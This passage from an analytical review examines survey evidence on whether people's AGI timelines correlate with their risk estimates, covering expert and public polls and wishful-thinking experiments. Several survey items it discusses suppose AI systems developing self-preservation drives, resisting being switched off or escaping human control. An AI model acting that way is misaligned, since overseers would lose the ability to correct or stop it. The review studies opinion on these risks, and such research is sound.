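The way participants were invited makes the link between their timelines and their risk estimates harder to interpret. Selection could have weakened the link if either a short timeline or a high risk estimate was enough to bring someone into the field, or it could have created the link if the invitations followed some other rule. The narrow range of timelines would also have weakened it.

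The organisers also asked how the field should spend its resources. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. The first group may think a takeover is more likely, or both groups may think it equally likely and the first may see preventing it as more urgent.

### Tools and agents

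In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about danger. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) responded. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

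Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

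Field reports that the tool view is associated with shorter AGI timelines, but these are desired timelines, so the clusters are not evidence about feasibility. Respondents said when we *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 1.8 among those who answered "never".

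Wishful thinking would produce this link between wanting AGI and believing that an off switch will work, because people who are keen to see AGI might convince themselves that it can be shut down. But the link could also arise without bias, since people who have concluded that the off switch won't work have an excellent reason not to want AGI built. This second explanation very likely accounts for at least part of the link.

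One of the nine statements concerns feasibility alone: "Existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI". Safety researchers agreed with it most, with an average of 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Safety researchers were also by far the least inclined to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

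However, the safety researchers' average ratings apparently come from only seven people, since this group made up about 9% of the sample and all nine of its averages are exact multiples of one-seventh. If their answers varied about as much as everyone else's, the true gap between safety researchers and academics on the feasibility statement could be anything from about 0.2 to 2.1 points. Most of them had also been through the same Cambridge fellowship, so their opinions were probably not independent.

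Selection could also easily produce the difference between the groups. A researcher who thinks current methods are a dead end has little reason to spend a career making the resulting systems safe. The statement covers only today's methods, so responses to it can't distinguish people who doubt only those methods, such as Gary Marcus, from people who think AGI is impossible.

Differences between professions don't show that individuals' beliefs about feasibility and danger are linked. Field's diagram of the strongest correlations between statements across the whole sample doesn't include the feasibility statement. This is weak evidence that opinions about current methods had little to do with opinions about danger in the combined sample.

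Opinion was divided on another statement, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". 42% agreed, and Field reports that the answers correlated highly with other beliefs. But the statement is badly flawed because it combines a judgment of feasibility with a judgment of danger. A person who expects AGI in five years and dreads it will disagree, but so will a person who expects it in five years and thinks it harmless, because distance isn't their reason for being calm. Someone who thinks AGI is eighty years off but wants preparations to start now will also disagree. Since the statement is partly about whether to worry, answers to it should correlate with answers to other statements about whether to worry, even if timelines have nothing to do with those other answers.

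Field attributes scepticism about catastrophic risks to unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with it were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

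These results fit the shared-source explanation well, but they don't show that reading the safety literature makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read it.

### A reading task with almost no effect

Field tested whether reading changes people's views. Respondents were randomly assigned one of four texts and rated the nine statements before and after reading it. One text was by Stuart Russell, an eminent AI researcher, on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Another was Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies, and the third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, and it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

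Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field took this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. She suggested that people may find it hard to update their beliefs and may also be defensive.

The result gives little support to defensiveness, which is only one possible explanation. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, two texts would have had to differ in effect by about 0.85 standard deviations for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and few short articles affect professionals that much. Many respondents had probably also seen the arguments before. An expert who had already taken Russell's argument into account should not change their mind on reading it again, however much they care about accuracy.

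Some of the written comments were scornful. One respondent objected to forecasts that extrapolate from a graph, saying that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows you can't do that. Such comments don't necessarily mean that the respondents were unmoved, because the coffee drinkers in Kunda's study also harshly criticized the research they read and still changed their estimates.

The task also varied only the arguments, not participants' stakes, so it tested persuasion and could not have detected motivated reasoning. A larger version could still test whether people's judgments of feasibility affect their judgments of danger. It would be good evidence of this if people who read only about the speed of AI progress, with nothing about danger, raised their estimates of conditional risk along with their estimates of feasibility.

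### Researchers who expect AI sooner

Where nobody has published correlations between individuals' answers, comparing groups is the next best option. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 18% figure in McAleese's table comes from this survey. It is the risk if such AI is developed, so the probability of developing it can't have been multiplied into the figure.

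| Group | Response rate | Median year with a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 6% |

The groups fall in the same order in every column of the table. Those that expected the AI earlier thought it more dangerous and were more willing to answer. But there are only four groups, and they differ in many other ways. One of the two AGI conferences was about the risks of AGI, and Müller and Bostrom had organised it themselves. The most natural explanation of the pattern is a shared premise, since people at the AGI conferences already took the idea of general machine intelligence seriously.

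The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many others like him stayed away, selection would have distorted the link among those who answered. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether it had happened.

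More recent comparisons are less consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050. Of these experts, 57.5% thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. They were more optimistic than the safety leaders and expected AGI later, even though the institute's definition covers only non-physical work and so should be easier to meet. The panel's superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on short-term questions, expected AGI slightly sooner, in 2047. Yet 69.8% of them expected a positive effect, so between these two groups, the one that expected AGI sooner was more optimistic.

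### Earlier dates without more fear

The most extensive evidence on AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that ran the same survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the last two waves and compares them with the first. The 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading AI venues. Its results are now a record of opinion in 2023, because AI has changed greatly in the three years since.

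This survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when this would be feasible. Then, assuming it would happen, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked similar questions in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their definition was slightly easier to meet, requiring machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks.

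| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (AI Impacts) | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 (AI Impacts) | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 (AI Impacts) | 2047 | 5% |

Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date came 13 years closer, but the median risk did not change. On McAleese's assumption, it should have risen by 13 points. A median can hide large shifts when people choose round numbers, but the other figures fell instead of rising. The mean went from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance went from 48% to 38%.

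The average probability that researchers gave to extreme outcomes, good and bad together, declined slightly, so they seem more likely to have moved towards the middle than to have made peace with something they now thought was coming. Making peace with it should have left them more hopeful as well as less afraid. Two effects could also have cancelled out, since researchers in 2023 had less time to prepare but had seen governments and the public start paying attention to AI safety.

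A simpler explanation is that most researchers had never connected the two questions. Only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when such AI would arrive. Someone who had given it little thought might revise the date after using ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, and still write 5% for disaster because 5% seems about right for something unlikely but serious.

The stable median is also compatible with a strong link between individuals' timelines and their risk estimates. If researchers with shorter timelines were always more worried, and everyone then moved their dates 13 years earlier without changing their risk estimates, the correlation would stay the same. The 2022 and 2023 waves also had different respondents. AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, although those from the original two gave very similar answers. Zhang and colleagues contacted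 people who had answered in 2016, but could match only 49 of them. That group's expected date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance.

Regional differences offer another clue. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. When told to assume it would exist, they gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, the same as researchers educated in North America. But Grace and colleagues also asked about the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, without telling respondents to assume that the AI would exist. On those questions, the median was 10% for respondents educated in Asia and 5% for those educated in North America or Europe.

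Multiplication would produce this pattern of a link to unconditional risk but none to conditional risk. But the difference in unconditional risk seems too large for multiplication alone to explain. To double the risk that way, one group would have to think the AI twice as likely ever to arrive, and an 11-year difference in expected dates doesn't suggest anything close to that. The medians may exaggerate a much smaller difference, since so many people answer 5% or 10%.

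Another result suggests that respondents weren't multiplying probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked one random group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked another how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. But 51% of the people asked about loss of control gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked the broader question. The gap could be due to chance, but if respondents had worked out the probabilities step by step, the broader question should have received the higher estimates.

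### Who answers, and how the wording matters

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys mostly worry that researchers concerned about AI risk are more likely to respond. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if they were three times as likely to respond, the share of all researchers giving disaster at least a 10% chance might be 20%, instead of the roughly 40% in the results.

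To avoid drawing mainly researchers alarmed about AI, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress, and in 2023 it paid respondents $50. Even so, only 15% of those it contacted took part. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* about the survey, Katja Grace points out that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm.

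The bias Christiano described would inflate the level of concern, but it could not by itself create a link between concern and timelines, because only concern would affect who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a second bias, towards researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If both enthusiastic and worried researchers are keen to respond, a real link between short timelines and high risk will look weaker than it is.

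Question wording affects timelines much more than risk estimates. In 2023, respondents who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The 50% date was 2047 for automating all tasks but 2116 for automating all occupations, although the two achievements are nearly the same. A researcher's stated timeline is evidently a rough measure of what they believe, which makes correlations with it look weaker than they are.

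### The correlation nobody has published

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Respondents split almost exactly in half over the importance of AGI, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These totals don't show how the two answers were related. Anywhere from none to all of the 36% could have thought AGI important, so the correlation could be anywhere from −0.75 to +0.75.

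Both questions are also imperfect measures. A person can think AGI is important without thinking it is near, and the catastrophe could come from systems much weaker than AGI. The catastrophe question also covers only this century, so it is closer to measuring unconditional risk than conditional risk.

AI Impacts' anonymised 2023 survey data, which are online, could provide a much better answer. The survey collected usable timelines for high-level machine intelligence from 1,714 people, and nearly all respondents also judged how its arrival would turn out. With that many pairs of answers, the 95% interval around a correlation would extend about 0.05 on either side, compared with about 0.25 for the safety leaders. Multiplication and selection would also be much less of a problem, because respondents judged the risk on the condition that high-level machine intelligence arrives, and few of them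 had made AI risk a special interest.

Yet nobody appears to have published this correlation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the survey data, but to find better ways of combining individual answers into a group timeline. In October 2025 Grace said the results of AI Impacts' 2024 wave were coming soon, but they don't seem to have appeared. In April 2026 the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still relied on the 2023 wave.

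An analysis should compare people who answered the timeline question in the same form, because the difference between forms (17 versus 34 years) would otherwise outweigh differences of opinion. The data can also be used to test whether people take feasibility into account when they estimate risk. Grace and colleagues asked randomly chosen respondents for the probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and asked others the same question without a deadline. If people do take feasibility into account, the deadline should lower the estimates of those with long timelines and make hardly any difference to those who expect the AI by 2040.

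## Surveys of the public, and a comparison with experts

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Experts who expected more from AI also tended to welcome it more, but members of the public didn't. This result is similar to the correlation between researchers' timelines and their fears, which AI Impacts never published, but it covers a broader set of predictions. They range from being humorous to destroying humanity, so the results are only partly about AGI.

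### Seventy-one scenarios

Each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, and how useful it was. They also rated what Brauner and colleagues call its value, meaning whether they would consider it positive or negative "assuming this development comes true". The researchers averaged each person's ratings on each scale and checked whether people with high averages on one scale also had high averages on another.

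| Correlation across people (95% interval) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and risk | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.27) |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.54) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |
| Likelihood and value | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.54) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Risk and benefit | −0.30 (−0.45 to −0.12) | −0.64 (−0.67 to −0.60) |

Members of the public who thought the developments were more likely also found them slightly riskier and slightly more useful, and these tendencies roughly cancelled out in their overall judgment. The difference between the experts' 0.39 and the public's 0.04 is much too large to be due to chance.

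This study is unusually informative because its value question required participants to assume that the development would happen. Its probability should therefore not have affected their answer, so multiplying value by probability can't explain why experts' likelihood and value ratings are correlated.

The risk question didn't tell people to assume that each development would happen, and they seem to have taken probability into account when they answered. On a scale from −100 to 100, experts put the personal risk from AI destroying humanity at 31, below the 42 they gave to AI independently writing scientific articles. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the order of those two could be due to chance, but extinction should have scored far above nearly everything else if the experts had ignored probability. They presumably rated the risk low because they thought extinction very unlikely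 (−76). When they had to assume that each development would happen, they gave extinction a value of −81 and the articles −14. The public's weak link between likelihood and risk may therefore arise partly because people factored likelihood into their risk ratings. The same could explain the weak link between likelihood and benefit, since the benefit question didn't tell people to assume the development either.

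### Why experts might expect what they welcome

Wishful thinking would produce the experts' pattern. An expert who wants AI to improve medicine may find it easy to believe that it will.

But the expert may also be making a sensible inference. Useful technologies attract money and customers, so an expert who thinks an AI system would help doctors has a reason to expect hospitals to buy it. This explanation fits the correlation with benefit, which is as strong as the one with value. Like wishful thinking, the inference goes from a development's merits to its probability, but it doesn't require the expert to want the development to happen.

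Knowledge could also explain a link between judgments of likelihood and value. Someone who has worked on medical imaging may know both that the systems are nearly ready and that they help. The public's answers offer a limited check on this idea. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed responses from the same 1,100 Germans, including a measure of "AI readiness", roughly how well people think they understand AI and can use it. Readiness correlated at 0.09 with likelihood and 0.22 with value. If it were the only thing connecting the two, they would correlate at 0.09 × 0.22, or about 0.02. So differences in familiarity among laypeople can't create much of a link, although years of professional experience might.

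Choice of career could also explain the correlation, because the "academic AI experts" are a mixed group. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, some from their own networks and others from publications and conference programmes, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 in the final sample, 77 were from Germany. Half had no more than five years' experience, and 11 described their knowledge of AI as basic. If some of them build AI systems and others study the harm such systems do, the builders would probably expect more from AI and also like it better. That would produce a correlation in the combined sample even if there were none within either group. The experts reported their subdiscipline, so Brauner and colleagues could test this. Selection could also have hidden part of a real link, as it may have done among the safety leaders.

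Finally, answering habits could contribute to these correlations. The high end of the scales meant "will happen", "high risk", "useful" and "positive", so if some respondents tended to choose high ratings, that would raise all the correlations, including the one between likelihood and risk.

Some evidence suggests that wishful thinking doesn't fully explain the experts' judgments. Experts who rated AI's value higher rated its risk lower, with a correlation of −0.42. Likelihood and value correlated at 0.39, so if likelihood were connected to risk only through value, likelihood and risk should correlate at about 0.39 × −0.42, or −0.16. The actual correlation was +0.14, and its interval excludes −0.16. Experts who gave higher likelihood ratings saw more risk than their value ratings would predict.

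A partial correlation shows this more directly. It estimates how likelihood and risk would correlate among people who gave AI the same value:

*partial correlation = (r<sub>LR</sub> − r<sub>LV</sub> × r<sub>RV</sub>) ÷ √((1 − r<sub>LV</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>RV</sub>²))*

Here L, R and V stand for likelihood, risk and value. The result is nearly the same for the experts (0.37) and the public (0.36). Among people who like AI equally well, those who expect more from it also see more risk. Answering habits would produce this pattern, as would taking probability into account when rating risk. It would also appear if some people expect AI to have large effects, both good and bad, while others expect it to change little.

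None of this rules out wishful thinking among the experts. It could contribute to the link alongside the other factors, but a survey that records each person's opinions only once can't measure how much.

### Comparing scenarios instead of people

Brauner and colleagues also averaged each scenario's ratings across everyone who rated it, then correlated those averages across the 71 scenarios. Likelihood and value correlated at 0.27 for the experts and 0.05 for the public. These correlations measure whether a group tends to welcome the developments it expects, while the earlier ones measure whether people who expect more than others also welcome more.

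The correlation across scenarios and the correlation across people can have opposite signs. Suppose everyone thinks that criminals are likely to misuse AI, which would be bad, and that AI is unlikely to improve our relationships, though it would be good if it did. Across those two scenarios, likelihood and value are negatively correlated. But if the people who rate both scenarios as slightly more likely also rate both as slightly better, the correlation across people is positive.

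The correlation across scenarios also depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote. Dropping two of them, AI destroying humanity and AI considering humans a threat, would lower the experts' correlation from 0.27 to 0.17. Dropping only the misuse of AI by criminals, which experts thought both extremely likely and extremely bad, would raise it to 0.35. The experts would look like wishful thinkers if the list included more unlikely catastrophes, and like pessimists if it included more everyday abuses. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of topics could have produced spurious correlations between scenarios.

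The correlation across people is less vulnerable to this because everyone's scenarios came from the same list. Chance could still contribute, since someone who happened to receive 15 likely and pleasant scenarios would have high averages for both. But even if the experts' averages differed only because they received different scenarios, the expected correlation would be about 0.27, and the observed correlation was 0.39.

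A better test of wishful thinking would combine the two approaches. To remove the effects of answering habits and general agreement about a scenario, the researchers could take each rating, subtract what is typical of that person and that scenario, and correlate what remains. This would show whether someone who likes a particular development unusually well also thinks it unusually likely. Brauner and colleagues report only the two kinds of average, but their data are open and include about 1,800 sets of ratings from experts and 16,500 from the public. A positive result would narrow the possible explanations, but it could still come from people reasonably expecting useful things to be built.

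### Risk, benefit and a general feeling about AI

The strongest pattern in the public's answers, which has little to do with feasibility, was that people who thought AI riskier also tended to think it less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30. Psychologists have found this inverse relationship for many technologies, and often attribute it to the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may bring the two ratings into line to avoid ambivalence.

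Members of the public took a median of 9.8 minutes to rate 15 scenarios on five scales each and answer the other questions, so many probably gave quick reactions. Still, an inverse relationship between perceived danger and usefulness can be reasonable. A diagnostic system that makes more mistakes is both more dangerous and less useful, so people who disagree about how well AI works should disagree about both.

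If most of the public did answer from a general feeling about AI, that feeling hardly affected their judgments of feasibility. Ratings of value correlated at −0.75 with risk and 0.87 with benefit, but at only 0.04 with likelihood. Any wishful thinking shared by the whole sample must therefore have been very weak, though opposite influences in different people could have cancelled out.

The pattern may differ elsewhere. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) reports a smaller study that used the same 71 scenarios with 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and most were young and well educated. Likelihood and personal risk correlated at 0.65 in the Chinese sample and 0.26 in the German sample, though the German estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Neither sample showed a reliable link between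 likelihood and value.

A correlation of 0.65 is hard to attribute to chance, even with 60 people. A habit of giving high ratings doesn't explain it well, because the Chinese participants who saw more risk saw less benefit. The severity effect would fit, since it makes frightening developments seem more likely. But the Chinese participants were more positive about AI on average than the Germans, so their average outlook would have been a poor predictor of how individual participants' opinions were related to each other.

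### Smarter-than-human AI

Averaged over all 71 scenarios, experts in the German study rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 compared with 13), less risky (19 compared with 35) and less bad overall (−4 compared with −20). On average, then, the group that thought AI developments more likely was also less worried about them, but the pattern was different in the scenarios closest to AGI and its dangers.

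| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | −4 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | −78 | −43 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was more likely to become more intelligent than humans, and also thought this would be worse.

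It's unclear how literally the public took the more extreme scenarios. On average, they rated AI destroying humanity less negatively than criminals misusing AI (−66). Perhaps some people found extinction too absurd to rate seriously, or marked it near the middle because they didn't expect it. If so, the value ratings of the strangest scenarios don't only reflect how good or bad people think those outcomes would be if they happened.

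*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey in which respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and if so, when. Of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults invited, 1,026 responded between June and October 2024. Only 28% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, while 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. At least one respondent in twenty must therefore have expected the second without the first. These answers aren't strictly contradictory, because a machine could outwit everyone and still be unable to do some manual jobs, but they suggest that people considered each question separately.

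Among those who gave dates, people who expected AI to match humans at all jobs sooner also expected everything else sooner:

| Development | Correlation with expected date of AI that can do all jobs |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 0.70 |
| Major improvement in living standards | 0.57 |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 0.44 |
| Major medical breakthroughs | 0.43 |
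| Major increase in unemployment | 0.41 |

People with short timelines tended to expect both the benefits and the harms of AI sooner. Some probably think AI is moving fast in general, and some may tend to choose the earlier options on a questionnaire. The correlations don't show that people with short timelines think AI is more dangerous, because someone who expects unemployment in five years instead of fifteen doesn't necessarily expect more of it.

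Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted respondents into three groups by which developments they expected to happen. About 47% were optimists, who mostly expected benefits and few harms. Another 42% were ambivalent. Most of them expected medical breakthroughs, but also mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% were sceptical of nearly all the developments, good or bad. This last group fits the idea that people who doubt AI's power have little reason to hope for its benefits or fear its harms.

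The researchers left human-level AI out of the sorting because they considered it neither good nor bad, so readers can't tell whether the optimists or the ambivalent thought it more feasible. The ambivalent were far more likely to expect uncontrollable superintelligence (65% compared with 11%), but that question combines feasibility and danger. A person might say no because they think such a machine is impossible or because they think people could control it.

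### Polls that report only separate totals

Several American polls have asked about both AI's future abilities and its dangers. The published results mostly give a total for each question, but these totals can still rule out some possibilities. In a 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, at least 45% of adults, or two-thirds of the first group, must have thought superhuman AI at least moderately likely but not extinction within 50 years.

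So most Americans who believed in superhuman AI in 2023 did not expect it to kill everyone within 50 years. They may still have been more worried than those who didn't believe in it. The survey totals are consistent with any correlation from −0.76 to +0.37 between the two views, each treated as yes or no. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults and found more worry about AI than in 2023, though most people still reported little.

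YouGov (2024) found that 44% of Americans thought AI would probably become more intelligent than people eventually, and another 14% thought it already was. In the same poll, 39% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. These totals imply that at least 19% of respondents thought AI was or would probably become more intelligent than people but did not report that concern, though they don't show exactly how much the two groups overlapped.

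In June 2025, YouGov found that 43% of 1,112 adult citizens were concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 37% in March. The published article gives no figures on when people expected advanced AI, so the rise could reflect a belief that it will arrive sooner, a belief that it would be more dangerous if it arrived, or both. Our World in Data charts two longer YouGov series, one on workers' worries about automation and one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Even if both rose, the charts wouldn't show that the same people had changed their minds about both.

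Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to measuring a change in feasibility judgments. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and more were concerned than excited. The summary reports these results separately, so it doesn't show whether the people surprised by AI's progress were also the concerned ones.

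Another poll shows why even a published correlation between judgments of feasibility and danger would need careful interpretation. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, reported by Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. At least a quarter of respondents must have rated both likely. AI could in principle match people at everything without surpassing them, but it seems more probable that many respondents find most statements about AI plausible when they hear them one at a time. That tendency alone could make the two judgments correlate.

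The public's timelines also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of an older American survey, the public gave a 54% probability that machines would be better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years. In Sweden, 72% said AI would never do all jobs as well as people. National differences may explain some of this gap, but someone who has barely thought about the matter may well write 50% when asked for a probability and tick "will not" when given a yes-or-no question. As with the AI researchers, such rough answers would make any link between timelines and worry look weaker than it is.

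The best data for testing the link may come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs in the United States. AIMS has asked people when they expect advanced AI, and in 2023 the median forecast for sentient AI was five years away. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses 1,099 adults' answers to a 2023 supplement, which asked about harm to themselves, the country and future generations, and about human extinction. People who perceived more risk trusted AI less (a correlation of −0.43) and were much more supportive of banning advanced AI (0.64). Solution aversion could explain the second result if people who disliked bans played down the risk, but people may also oppose a ban simply because they see little danger.

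That analysis doesn't include timelines. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, says the institute ran AIMS again in 2025 with another supplement, but gives no results comparing timelines with worry. The 2023 data are public, so if the same respondents answered both sets of questions, anyone could check whether those who expected advanced AI soonest were also the most afraid of it.

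## Experiments on motivated belief outside AI

None of these surveys could show whether a wish or a fear had changed anyone's answer. Psychologists and economists studying other subjects have created wishes experimentally, usually by giving people a small stake in an outcome and then asking how likely it is. Most of these outcomes are nothing like AGI, but the experiments are the best available evidence on whether hope and dread can change a belief, and by how much.

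### Dread of an electric shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest evidence that people judge an outcome less likely because they dread it. In its first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory could receive electric shocks to the wrist, at a strength each had rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. On each trial, a striped patch flashed for 150 milliseconds and participants said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt carried a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. Accurate answers earned money, so someone who cared only about pay would have reported what they saw.

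Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by subtracting each person's accuracy on dangerous patterns from their accuracy on safe ones. Poor eyesight would lower both scores equally, so it wouldn't produce a gap. The dangerous tilt also changed from left to right during the session, so a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce a gap either. Three more experiments, all online, replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

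| Threat and task | Participants | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock; tilt of one patch | 60 | 4.1 |
| Loss of money; tilt of one patch | 221 | 16.5 |
| Loss of money; overall tilt of eight patches | 426 | 4.3 |
| Loss of money; majority colour among 100 dots | 407 | 8.5 |

All four gaps are statistically significant, and the researchers found the effect again when they repeated the shock experiment with 50 people. Across the four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones, so the threat reduced their advantage over guessing by almost a third.

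The effect looks smaller when measured as a change in belief. If safe and dangerous patterns came up equally often, those accuracy figures mean that people reported the dangerous one about 46% of the time instead of 50%. In the shock experiment, participants also stated how confident they were in each answer. The average probability they gave to having seen the dangerous pattern was 48.6%, so dread shifted their beliefs by only about one and a half points from the true rate of 50%.

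Engelmann and colleagues had a theory of when the effect should be larger. Believing that the pattern was safe is comforting, but it costs the person some of the money for accuracy, and it takes effort to believe something against the evidence. If people choose the belief that strikes the best balance, then:

*wishful thinking = 2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ)*

Z is how bad the shock is, q is the chance of getting it after a dangerous pattern, σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating it, and M is the bonus for accuracy. λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore grow with the threat and shrink when the evidence is clear or the bonus is large.

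Only the prediction about clear evidence held up in every experiment. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest ones. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but didn't reliably increase wishful thinking. Multiplying the bonus by as much as 200 made no difference in the first three experiments. A bigger bonus reduced wishful thinking only in the dot-counting task, where participants could take up to 40 seconds, and only among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Money seems to help only when it gets people to collect better evidence.

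Participants also showed stable differences in wishful thinking, which correlated at about 0.5 between one half of the trials and the other. Most people leaned towards the safe pattern, but some leaned towards the dangerous one.

### Hope, guesses and probabilities

The evidence that hoping for gains leads to wishful thinking is weaker. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the monetary outcomes to some participants as losses and to others as gains. The people facing losses were wishful again, but those hoping for gains leaned slightly towards pessimism, perhaps because they were bracing themselves for disappointment.

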